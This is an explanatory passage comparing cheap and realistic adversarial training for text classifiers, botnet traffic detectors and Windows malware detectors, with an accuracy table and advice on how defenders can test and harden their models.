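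*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* tested this in three domains. For text, the easy-to-generate examples came from DeepWordBug, which changes letters, as in "pKorly executed comedy", and the realistic ones came from TextFooler, which replaced "poorly" with "faintly". For network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), the researchers compared PGD with FENCE, an attack that follows rules about traffic. For Windows malware, they compared PGD and MoEvA2 with AIMED. In each domain, they trained models on equal numbers of easy-to-generate and realistic examples.

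The table shows each model's accuracy on realistic adversarial examples. For the text models, these examples came from PWWS, another word-replacement attack not used in their training.

| Data | No hardening | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News articles | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
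| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% (PGD) | 95.2% |

For text, the examples that were easier to produce provided part of the benefit. The paper reports a largest shortfall of 16.94 points, which is correct for PWWS on the tweets. Against TextFooler, the shortfall was 24 points, but the better model in that comparison had trained on TextFooler.

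The text attacks count as realistic in this study only because they are built by replacing words with synonyms. But in Dyrmishi and colleagues' later survey, readers suspected more than 60% of the reviews that TextFooler and PWWS had altered. So the text results are stronger evidence about defending against word replacement than about defending against texts that people would accept.

For botnet traffic, training on PGD examples protected models against FENCE as well as training on FENCE examples did, although none of the PGD examples satisfied the traffic rules. Both attacks changed the vectors in similar directions and made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443. A model that learned to resist this change in impossible traffic could also resist it when the traffic was realistic. PGD training also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less than FENCE training did.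 But the models were tested only against FENCE, so a score of 100% does not show that they would resist every realistic attack.

For Windows malware, the examples that were easy to produce hardly helped. MoEvA2's examples satisfied all the written rules, but training on them lowered accuracy against AIMED from 76.3% to 75.8%. PGD and MoEvA2 changed the vectors in different directions from AIMED, and by much smaller amounts. PGD may also have been at a disadvantage because it needs a model with gradients. The detector was a random forest, which has none, so the researchers used a neural network to generate PGD's examples.

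Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples for text and malware brought no lasting gain either. The researchers concluded that if such examples do not help on a small scale, they never will. Two domains are too few to support that conclusion, but the result suggests trying a small batch before generating a large one.

### Testing the worst case or estimating the real threat

A defender has good reasons to start with attacks that are easy to run, such as PGD, which standard software libraries include. A quick test may expose a weakness long before anyone has built a realistic attack. It is risky to dismiss that weakness because today's tools produce broken objects. Attackers can repair their tools, as Scano and colleagues did with the transplantation attack.

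However, relying on a cheap test can lead a company to waste money. A company that hardened its malware detector with PGD might believe it was safer, even though the detector would resist AIMED hardly any better than before. A company choosing between two detectors could also pick the worse one if it compared them on feature vectors that no program can have. For these decisions, it needs to test detectors on working programs.

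Even a verified success rate is only a lower limit on what attackers could achieve, apart from sampling error, because an untested attack may succeed more often. A raw success rate is not necessarily an upper limit. For example, AdvDroidZero's raw rate against Drebin was 84%, but DroidBreaker's adjusted rate was 86%.

A defender can first try hardening a model with adversarial examples that are quick to generate, then test the result on a smaller set of verified objects. At the speeds measured for Windows malware, PGD would generate 1,500 training examples in about three seconds. AIMED would need about four hours to produce 323 working programs for the test, if every attempt succeeded.
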